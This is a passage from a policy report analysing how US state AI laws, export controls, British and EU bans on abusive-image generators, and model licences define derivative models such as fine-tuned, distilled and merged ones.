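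| Text | Status | Compute threshold | Money test | Models made from a covered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed 2024 | Over 10²⁶ | Training cost over $100 million | Covers copies and some modified copies; a large fine-tune is a new covered model |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version (New York) | Replaced March 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Training cost, and developer's total spending, over $100 million | Covers distilled models costing over $5 million |
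| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Counts the developer's own modifications |
| RAISE Act, amended | Applies from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Applies from January 2027, with main duties a year later | Over 10²⁶ | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $50 million for any duties | Commerce could define a substantial modification |

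The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate what happens after deployment. Fine-tuning a published model fits both categories, since it happens after one company's deployment but is also the development of another model. A state might therefore be unable to restore a derivative clause during those three years.

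### How a capable model stays under the line

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend on the computation used to train it. Pistillo and Villalobos examine methods that weaken this link by building on work already done. They wrote in response to a 2023 federal executive order, the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, but their analysis applies equally to the newer laws.

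Fine-tuning is the simplest case. A developer can train a model to just below the line and then add more training, also below the line when counted alone. Pistillo and Villalobos would count the addition once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute, whether it comes all at once or in instalments. They get this figure from a published formula for how a model's prediction error falls as compute rises. They treat a 2 per cent fall in error as the smallest that is reliably detectable, and the formula gives the compute needed for it as

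0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 per cent more than before. This has a clearer basis than the EU's one-third, but it measures general ability. Some methods greatly improve performance on particular tasks with 1 per cent of the original compute or less, as the paper acknowledges, and the formula has no bearing on whether a model still refuses dangerous requests.

The state laws are stricter than this proposal about a developer's own fine-tuning, since they count all of it, with no 15 per cent minimum, but looser about fine-tuning by anyone else, which they apparently ignore until that person has used 10²⁶ operations.

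Distillation is harder for these laws to handle. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They describe a company that trains a teacher model above the compute threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model below the threshold. Under SB 53, the company would still be a frontier developer because of the teacher, and a large frontier developer would have to assess the risks of using the teacher internally. But the company could release the student without a report, and the law only encourages it to report incidents involving models below the threshold. A different company that made the student from the teacher's public outputs might have no duties.

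The paper suggests that SB 1047's derivative clause might have covered such student models. This seems doubtful, because every part of the clause required a copy of a covered model, and a distilled model is not a copy.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose either covering every model distilled from a teacher model above the compute threshold, which is close to New York's 2025 clause without the cost floor, or lowering the threshold for distilled models by the amount of compute that distillation saves, to about 10²⁵ operations in the United States. Both remedies depend on knowing that a model was distilled, and perhaps only its maker knows. The paper also covers adding new parameters to a trained model, which can save 20 to 76 per cent of the compute, and letting a model use more compute when it answers. The state laws would count the first if the developer did it to its own model, but they do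 not count the second.

### Why legislatures left derivatives out

In the opening findings of SB 53, the legislature explained that it wanted to address the "very most advanced" systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It accepted that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that this might require another law. A clause on derivatives would have applied to many of the companies the legislature was trying to spare.

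The change in the kind of law also made derivatives a less pressing issue. SB 1047 imposed duties to prevent harm, so it had to specify who was responsible when one company released a model and another altered it. A law that mostly requires large companies to publish their plans can leave this unspecified. It relies on the original developer to consider fine-tuning before release and describe its response. This is reasonable for models that stay on a company's servers, because the company can monitor customers' fine-tuning and cut off access. With open weights, the plan has to work before publication because the developer can do little afterwards.

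New York and Illinois also had a strong reason to match California by the time they settled their texts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Companies find a single definition much easier to follow, but any gap in California's wording is now in all three laws.

### The frontier laws on the four tests

Courts should find the current state laws fairly easy to apply. A company's revenue is a matter of record, and the company knows how much compute it used, though outsiders may have trouble checking. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by January 2027, and the reviewers must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The term "substantially modified" is vaguer and may cause disputes. SB 1047 would have been much harder to apply, since lawyers could not agree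 on which fine-tuned models its derivative clause included.

The laws cover few new variants. They apply to a developer's improvements to its own model, which closes the gap that Pistillo and Villalobos found in SB 1047, but to almost nothing that other people make from that model. New York's distillation clause would have added only a few models, mostly from companies already covered.

These laws spare harmless models very well for now. Almost none of the fine-tuned, merged and quantised models on Hugging Face create duties for their makers. But the threshold may cover too much later. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the best models of their time. The revenue test will protect smaller companies from the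 heaviest duties, but not a large company with an unremarkable model.

SB 53 is less than a year old and the other two state laws have not started to apply, so it is too early to judge any effect on supply. A company cannot escape the revenue test by moving its models to a subsidiary, because affiliates' revenue counts. It could more easily release distilled models that fall below the threshold for covered models. Companies already have good commercial reasons to do this, since small models are cheaper to run, so if such releases increase, it will be hard to tell whether the laws contributed.

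## US export controls and the exemption for published weights

Federal export controls regulate where a model's weights may go, unlike the state laws, which regulate the companies that develop frontier models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department wrote a rule that would have required a licence to send the most advanced weights abroad, with an exemption for any model whose weights were public. The department dropped the rule before anyone had to comply, but its text is still worth reading closely because it deals with derivatives in more detail than any of the state laws.

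### The January 2025 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in 2025. The bureau proposed to control the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, including models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. It would normally have refused a licence, but most exports to companies based in 18 friendly countries and territories could go ahead without one if the recipient met security conditions. The rule placed no new limits on using a model through an app or over the internet.

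The bureau argued that weights should be controlled because whoever holds them can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and because a single leak is permanent once anyone can copy the files. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers.

The bureau gave two reasons for exempting published weights. First, no published model was known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the best published models were less capable than the best closed ones. Second, the bureau judged that the benefits of open weights, such as safety research by small groups and translation software made by small companies, outweighed the risks for now. It promised to keep watching the risks.

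### How derivatives inherited the exemption

A model built from a published one was also exempt, unless its maker had added a great deal of training. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a moving benchmark, whichever was higher. The benchmark was the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. (The bureau's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, so the explanation and the regulation disagree.)

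The table applies the rule to six models, on the assumption that the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that matching it would take the same number.

| Model | Operations counted | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| The same model after its developer publishes the weights | 2 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Private fine-tuned copy of the closed model | Just over 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
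| The best published model, with 2 × 10²⁵ of private further training | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | No |
| The best published model, with 3 × 10²⁵ of private further training | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes, unless its maker publishes it |
| Small model trained on the closed model's unpublished outputs | Just over 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes, unless its maker publishes it |

A derivative therefore took its status from its base model. Fine-tuning or quantising a controlled model did not remove the controls, and fine-tuning a published model almost never brought it under control. The fine-tuning job of 10 million tokens in the section on the EU would have been about six million times too small. Even a developer who passed the limit could avoid the controls by publishing the result. Every derivative that anyone can download from Hugging Face would therefore have been exempt, whatever its base and however much training went into it.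 The only derivatives of open models still controlled were very large ones that their makers kept private.

The bureau's rule treated distillation more strictly. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the compute used to train that closed model (the teacher) also counted toward the new model's (the student's) total. Unlike New York's 2025 clause, the rule set no conditions on the student's size, capabilities or cost, and it added up compute along a chain of teachers and students, counting each training run once. A developer could still have avoided counting the teacher's compute by keeping the teacher's share of the data below a tenth, or by publishing either the data or the student.

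The moving benchmark also affected closed models. The rule exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal weights when better ones were free. This exemption was sensible, but it meant that a publisher anywhere in the world could have weakened the control by releasing a better model. If a Chinese company had published a model as good as the best American ones, closed American models of that standard would have become exempt.

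*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the exemption for leaving most open-source development outside the export control system. That is accurate, but the bureau had few alternatives. It could have required a licence to publish weights. Once a developer has published them, the bureau has no export left to license, because foreign users already have the files and can make their own versions.

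### Withdrawal

The rule would have been the first export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Those objections apply mostly to the rule's limits on chip exports, and the announcement does not discuss derivatives or published weights.

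The bureau promised a replacement but took 18 months to formally repeal the text, so the control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026.

### The Anthropic directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to models that stay on their developer's servers, which the 2025 rule had deliberately left alone. In a signed letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

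Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* adds that the company considered the problem narrow and had received no detailed written explanation. On 30 June Lutnick wrote again to say that a licence was no longer required, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

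The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and gets an answer. Under the export regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who uses Fable never sees its weights, design or source code. The bureau itself has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

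The government's best reply would be that users can distil a model from its answers, so access amounts to a slow release. The essay's objection is that programmers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the compiled program as this kind of export. The comparison is fair, although distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

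Whether or not it was lawful, the directive worked quickly. Every user depended on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could cut them all off within hours or days. None of them could quantise or merge the models, and anyone distilling them could no longer collect new answers. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same directive would have changed very little, because foreign users would have kept their copies and the regulations do not cover published software.

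In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process based on technical facts. For open-weight models, the government would have to make that decision before release.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese open models

In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the argument moved to foreign models. Some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott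 Bessent saying sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

Any such restriction has to define "Chinese model." Qwen itself is easy to classify, but it is hard to say whether models derived from it should count. The city of Rio de Janeiro, for example, has its own model built on Qwen. The table shows how three possible definitions would classify it.

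| A ban on | Rio's model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models developed by Chinese companies | Probably allowed | Anyone can fine-tune a banned model and offer the result under a new name |
| Those models and everything derived from them | Banned | Covers at least 151,448 Qwen derivatives, by Hugging Face's count |
| AI services run from China | Allowed | Does not apply to weights that people download and run elsewhere |

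The right choice depends on the purpose of the ban. The Lawfare article lists worries that include sensitive data flowing to Beijing, censorship, and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If the aim is to protect data, Rio's model should be allowed, because a city that runs the weights on its own computers need not send Alibaba anything. If the aim is to prevent censorship, the ban might still need to cover Rio's model, because a model may keep behavior from its original training after someone fine-tunes it. If the aim is to prevent attacks, nationality is a poor test, because an American open model of equal ability would be just as dangerous.

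Bans on government purchases raise the same question on a smaller scale. If a city council may not buy Alibaba's models but the ban does not mention derivatives, an American supplier could sell it a product built on Alibaba's Qwen. A ban that includes derivatives requires the council to know which model each one it buys was built from, and suppliers may be unable or unwilling to prove this.

Distillation makes origin even harder to define. If the officials' allegations are right, some Chinese developers trained their models partly on the outputs of American ones. A rule based strictly on descent would have to classify those models as both Chinese and American. Going by the developer's headquarters avoids this problem, but it treats Rio's model as simply Brazilian.

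Supporters of the industry letter had a reasonable point that banning open models would hurt many users who have nothing to do with the alleged distillation. But Tech Policy Press also reasonably argues that the industry campaign "overshot its mark", because this harm does not justify exempting open models from duties to reduce risk. It proposes requiring developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. That duty would address dangerous models more directly than a ban based on nationality, though American regulators would have trouble enforcing it against a developer in China.

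### Hosting sites and cloud companies

If regulators cannot reach the developer or recall the weights, they can try regulating the companies between developers and users. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for the government to abandon export controls that don't work, and also points to the firms that provide access to models.

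The two main kinds of intermediary are hosting sites such as Hugging Face, which distribute weights, and cloud companies, which rent out the computers that run them. A hosting site can quickly remove a model's page, along with any derivatives whose uploaders have named their base model. It can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, and other users may upload the model again, as happened with MPT-7B.

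Cloud companies have more control over large models than small ones. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when quantised to four bits per weight, so most users have to rent a machine or pay someone who has one. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes at the same precision and runs on an ordinary laptop. A rule for cloud companies would therefore affect the most capable open models, until someone distils them into smaller ones.

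Export controls on open models could heavily burden ordinary users. An article in Just Security, another legal website, argues that they would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. A separate Just Security article argues more broadly that export controls can gain time but are unlikely to succeed when developers on every continent are adapting open models. These objections are weaker against a rule under which a handful of cloud companies must refuse one named model than against a rule covering everybody. But the narrower rule would work by listing models, so anyone could get around it by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

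### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to control what people publish, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. If publishing weights is speech, requiring a licence to do so may be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way.

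This answer is practical because it lets lawmakers design a system before the courts settle the question. American courts have generally expected licensing of speech to have clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. The June directive would have done badly by that measure. It came without warning in a confidential letter, and cited a regulation about military intelligence without identifying any military-intelligence use of the models. With these protections, the government could still refuse a licence for a dangerous model, but it would have to explain why.

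Free-speech principles already affect the choice of legal tools. The Harvard essay traces the exemption for published software to them. It also describes the Berman Amendment, which prevents the president from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials". The Treasury's sanctions mostly rely on those powers, so Bessent's proposal could conflict with the amendment. The Legion Legaltech lawsuit included the argument that even a hosted model is informational material. That argument seems stronger for published weights, which are files that people share and study.

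### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

The administration eventually replaced the 2025 rule with one that controls chips but not weights. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such companies on that scale have 90 days to get a licence. The same document formally repeals the 2025 rule, including its control on weights.

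Like controls on precursor chemicals, the rule restricts an input rather than the finished product. It has an advantage over controlling weights because chips are physical objects that nobody can copy. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing a loophole that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

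The rule mainly affects the training of new base models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. For 16-bit numbers, that comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second.

At that speed, which real chips never sustain, 10²⁶ operations would take a little over four years, and the fine-tuning job of 10 million tokens about six seconds. A Chinese company can therefore make almost any ordinary derivative without coming near the threshold. It could also try to split a larger job between several data centres, though the rule adds together linked centres that share work.

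The rule affects Rio because Brazil is one of five countries to which exports of advanced chips now need a licence, with an exception for American companies. The licence is required because buyers might divert the chips. A Brazilian developer may therefore struggle to buy chips, regardless of whether its model is based on Qwen or an American model.

### Published-weight and origin rules on the four tests

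Courts could apply the exemption for published weights more easily than almost any other definition in drug or AI law, since they would only have to check whether the public can download the model. To apply the limits on further training and distillation, they would have needed evidence from developers' records. An origin rule is as easy to apply as the exemption when it covers only the original developer's models. If it also covers derivatives, courts need proof of which model a derivative was built from, and that proof may be unavailable. The June directive is unclear, because lawyers could not agree on whether using a hosted model was an export.

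The 2025 rule would have covered new variants of closed models well, including fine-tuned and quantised copies and many distilled ones, but it would have covered variants of open models very badly. An origin rule that names only the developer does not cover variants that other companies make.

The exemption spared every derivative, whether harmless or harmful. A ban on every model descended from Qwen would catch many that their makers use for ordinary work. The June directive was also far too broad, because it was meant to keep two models from foreigners but took them away from Americans too.

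Nobody enforced the 2025 rule, so it had no measurable effect on supply. The directive cut off two models for 18 days. It took effect faster than any other measure in either field, but it depended on a single company controlling every copy. The November rule is only weeks old. It may slow the arrival of new Chinese base models, and therefore of new families of derivatives, but people can still modify the models that Chinese companies have already published.

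## Bans on AI models made to produce abusive sexual images

In 2026 Britain and the European Union passed laws against AI tools for making sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. These laws apply regardless of how much compute went into a model or which model it came from. They depend mainly on what someone made the tool for, so a fine-tuned model far too small to count under the EU's one-third rule can still be illegal.

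### The British offence

Making, sharing or possessing sexual images of children, including images made with AI, was already a crime in Britain. But the models that people adapted to produce them were legal, according to a Home Office factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years.

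The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers any "thing" that is "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" these images. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so a file of weights counts even if nobody has built an app around it. The word "facilitating" helps the definition cover adapters, which produce no images on their own.

British courts have worked with similar wording since 1953, when the law defined an offensive weapon to include any article "made or adapted for use for causing injury". The definition also covers ordinary articles that someone carries intending to injure people with them. The AI offence has no equivalent category, so someone who downloads a general image model and plans to misuse it does not commit this offence by having the model. Any illegal images they make are a separate crime.

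A person charged with possessing a tool has a defence if they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person charged with possessing or supplying one also has a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The defendant must prove either defence, whereas under the US Analogue Act prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew. Other defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

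The Act creates matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland, but the Scottish offence is narrower. It covers tools for making photographs and realistic imitations of them, while the offence elsewhere in the UK also covers tools for making certain drawings and other non-photographic images.

It is unclear whether the offence is in force. Ministers choose when most of the Act begins, and the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marks this offence as prospective, with no start date. That text may be out of date. It also marks an offence about violent pornography as prospective, but Powell reports in *MOJ circular*, a notice from a safeguarding training company, that this offence was in force by November. Powell's list of offences newly in force does not include the one on AI tools.

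### Tools for making fake intimate images of adults

Since 29 June 2026, Britain has had a separate offence for tools that create fake intimate images of adults. It covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a tool "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", but not possessing one. The maximum sentence is three years.

The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant was making or supplying the tool for that use. A seller therefore can't escape liability by claiming an innocent intention that nothing else supports. Sellers have a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool to make images without the depicted person's consent.

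This offence also covers someone who advertises an unmodified general model as a way to undress people in photographs, because they are supplying it for that use, whatever its developer made it for. The child-image offence may not cover the equivalent case, because it applies only if someone made or adapted the tool for the purpose. A seller who did neither might still be guilty of assisting another crime.

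### The European prohibitions

The European Commission's proposed changes to the AI Act, published in November 2025, did not include a ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added one the following spring, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In comments to the Council, Ireland supported prohibiting systems that "enable the generation" of abusive sexual images. Finland objected to new prohibitions because they could delay the rest of the package, which companies needed well before August.

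The amending regulation came into force on 27 July. It prohibits placing the banned systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

The bans cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material about an identifiable person without that person's consent. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Editing an existing image does not count as manipulation unless it exposes more of the person's body or changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. Software that sharpens a photograph or corrects its colours should therefore fall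 outside the bans.

The EU went further than Britain in restricting general-purpose tools. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), written in May before the final adoption, describes a ban on systems designed to produce abusive sexual images and on a wider group that could reasonably be expected to produce them. A company with a general image generator therefore has a reason to install safeguards even if it never intended anyone to make such images.

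The EU's wording is also narrower because it covers AI *systems*. Under the AI Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. An app that undresses people in photographs is clearly a system, but a file of weights alone may not be. The Act also largely exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, leaving them to national criminal law. Publishing a prohibited system under an open-source licence does not exempt it.

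| | British child-image offence | British adult-image offence | EU prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a tool illegal | Someone made or adapted it for this use | A reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied it for this use | Design for this use, or outputs that could reasonably be expected |
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering | Making, adapting, supplying, offering | Placing on the market, putting into service, using |
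| Maximum penalty | 5 years in prison | 3 years in prison | Fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start date | None in the official text | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

### "Made or adapted for" and "capable of"

A law could instead ban any model *capable of* producing abusive images. Such a ban would be much broader, because many general image models can produce them unless the developer has prevented it, and users can often remove the safeguards from published weights. It would cover a model tuned for fashion photography if the tuning had accidentally weakened those safeguards.

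Britain's blanket drug ban defines the substances it covers by what they are "capable of", but it protects harmless uses through exemptions and a test of what the seller expected buyers to do. A capability rule for image models would need similar limits, and would soon depend on the model's purpose again.

The two definitions also require different evidence. To prove purpose, prosecutors can use the training data, the model's name and description, the places where the seller advertised it, and messages to customers. Much of this resembles the evidence against the spice company Zencense. Training data is probably the strongest evidence when police can find it, but a few illegal images in a very large general collection would not show that the developer intended the model to produce more. Purpose is much harder to prove if the developer has deleted the data and given the file a generic name.

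Someone has to test a model to prove that it can produce such images. One illegal output is enough proof, but even many failed attempts don't rule out the capability. The result also depends on the tester's skill and persistence, so the law would have to say how much effort counts.

The best argument for a capability rule is that the original developer can act before publication, when safeguards are most useful. A developer who carelessly releases a general model does not commit Britain's child-image offence. The Home Office factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. The EU's wider category covers some of that carelessness without banning every capable model. But it is uncertain how the category would apply to open weights, since a developer could install good safeguards and still reasonably expect strangers to remove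 them.

### Safety testing and hosting sites

A developer who checks whether a model can produce illegal images may commit a crime if the model produces one. The British Act therefore lets ministers authorise testers and give them a defence. Punishment depends on a tool's purpose, but Parliament wanted capability investigated too, so the Act defines testing to include both whether someone may have made or adapted a tool for illegal material and whether people could use it to create such material.

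AI developers and charities could become authorised testers, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Testing remains voluntary, and some campaigners wanted the government to do more, as the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports. The power to authorise testers has been in force since June, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations under it. The offences it can cover include possessing a child-image generator and creating fake intimate images of adults, but not making or supplying an adult-image generator, though ministers can add that offence.

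Orrick says that the EU ban on systems producing child abuse material is subject to a "without right" defence under national law. Older EU legislation on child abuse images uses the same phrase to let countries protect work done for purposes such as medicine or science. A tester may therefore be protected in one member state but not another.

Britain and the EU treat hosting sites similarly. Under both British offences, a site that stores a user's file is not guilty if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out. The EU's general rules for online services also protect hosts that do not know about illegal content and act quickly once they do. Neither makes a host criminally responsible simply for failing to inspect every upload. This is sensible for a repository with millions of models, but it means someone else often has to find the illegal ones first.

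### How common these models are

Most official figures count images, not the tools that made them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove child abuse images online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase in the Home Office factsheet implies that the IWF had found 13 the year before. IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These numbers depend partly on how hard analysts look, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase in videos. The factsheet also gives one example involving models, an anonymous web page with links to models adapted to depict 128 named victims of abuse.

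The Oxford Internet Institute's *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined the metadata of models on Hugging Face and on another site that specialises in image generation. It identified almost 35,000 public model variants made to reproduce an identifiable person, most of them on the specialist site. The count covers depictions of real people in general, not only sexual ones. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each.

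Women were the subjects of 96 per cent of the variants. Some of these women were celebrities, but others were social media users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the variants showed signs that their makers intended them for producing sexual images without the subject's consent. The study could not establish what each downloader did with them, and some may have been for parody or fan art.

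The method worked because uploaders openly described what their models were for. A ban based on purpose gives them a good reason to stop describing it. Counts using the same method could then fall even if the number of models stayed the same, and police would lose some of the evidence that is easiest to get.

The specialist site banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, equal to about a seventh of the number the Oxford researchers had counted. The ban may still have made the models harder to find, since people can browse much more easily on a dedicated site with search tools and example images than in a general repository.

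### Purpose-based bans on the four tests

Courts should be able to apply "made or adapted for" to the clearest cases, such as a model trained on abuse images and sold to offenders. They already make similar judgements about weapons. Tools with several uses will be harder to judge, particularly under the EU's wider category. The Home Office only published its police guidance on the adult offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October, and no court is known to have ruled on what any of the new provisions mean.

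The bans cover new variants well when there is evidence that a model was made to produce abusive sexual images. They need no amendment when a new base model appears, and they cover distilled models as readily as fine-tuned ones. The British child-image offence does not cover a general model that offenders use unchanged. It may also not cover a merged model that can produce illegal images if its maker had another aim.

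These bans are very good at sparing harmless models, because they target a purpose that ordinary fine-tuning, quantisation and merging don't serve. The main risk is that they cover safety researchers, whose protection depends on British regulations and the national laws of EU countries. The EU's wider category could also burden developers of general image tools, though a duty to take precautions is much lighter than a ban on every capable model.

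There is very little evidence yet about how these bans affect supply. The EU prohibitions are days old, the British adult offence has been in force for about five months, and the child-image offence may not be in force yet. The best evidence comes from the specialist site's own ban, which removed thousands of models from a prominent place but did not stop people sharing many of them elsewhere. Britain's possession offence could eventually help with copies that have already spread, because police could charge someone for keeping one even if they could not identify its maker.

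## Model licences and technical tests of a model's ancestry

A ban on everything made from Qwen, or a clause on derivatives like SB 1047's, works only if a court can decide what counts as a derivative and someone can prove that a particular model is one. Developers already define derivatives in the licences for their published weights, and researchers have built tests of whether one model descends from another.

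### Three definitions of a derivative

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) uses the term "derivative works" without defining it. Anyone who distributes a Llama model, a derivative work, or a product or another AI model that contains either must pass on the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Under a separate provision, which covers distillation, anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to train or improve a model and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same wording.

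Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the duties differ because a model trained on Llama's outputs may not be based on Llama or contain any of it. Its developer therefore only has to include "Llama" in the model's name. Earlier, for Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta banned the use of outputs to train other models. Like New York's 2025 distillation clause, the current rule seems to cover only one generation. It applies to a model trained on Llama's outputs, but that model's own outputs are not outputs of Llama, so the rule does not seem to reach models trained on them.

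Responsible-AI licences, which restrict what people may do with a model, define derivatives more broadly. The licence that CompVis (2022), a research group, used for the image generator Stable Diffusion covers all modifications and works based on the model. It also covers any other model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights, internal activity or outputs "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly". Its examples are distillation and training on synthetic data. BigScience, a research collaboration, uses the same definition in its licence, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB. Because the other model must be meant to perform similarly, the definition excludes, for example, a program that learns from the generator's pictures how to spot fakes. People could also dispute how similar the performance must be.

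Apache 2.0, the most common licence for open-weight models, was written for software. It defines a derivative work as one that is based on the original and has changes that amount, as a whole, to "an original work of authorship". The definition excludes works that remain separable from the original. A court might doubt that averaging two sets of weights by formula is authorship. A distilled student model is probably separable from its teacher, and an adapter distributed on its own may be separable too.

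| Licence | Merged models | Models trained on outputs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Covered | Naming rule only | Pass on the licence, display "Built with Llama", follow Meta's use policy |
| Stable Diffusion's responsible-AI licence | Covered | Covered if meant to perform similarly | Follow the restrictions on use |
| Apache 2.0 | Unclear | Probably not covered | Pass on the licence and notices |

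The broadest definition is also the most contested. *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, is about a draft licence with a very similar clause and about attempts to apply licence terms to distillation.

### The 500 most-downloaded models

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found that 85.0 per cent stated a licence, but only 21.2 per cent referred to a use policy, which lists prohibited uses of the model. Permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, applied to 61.4 per cent.

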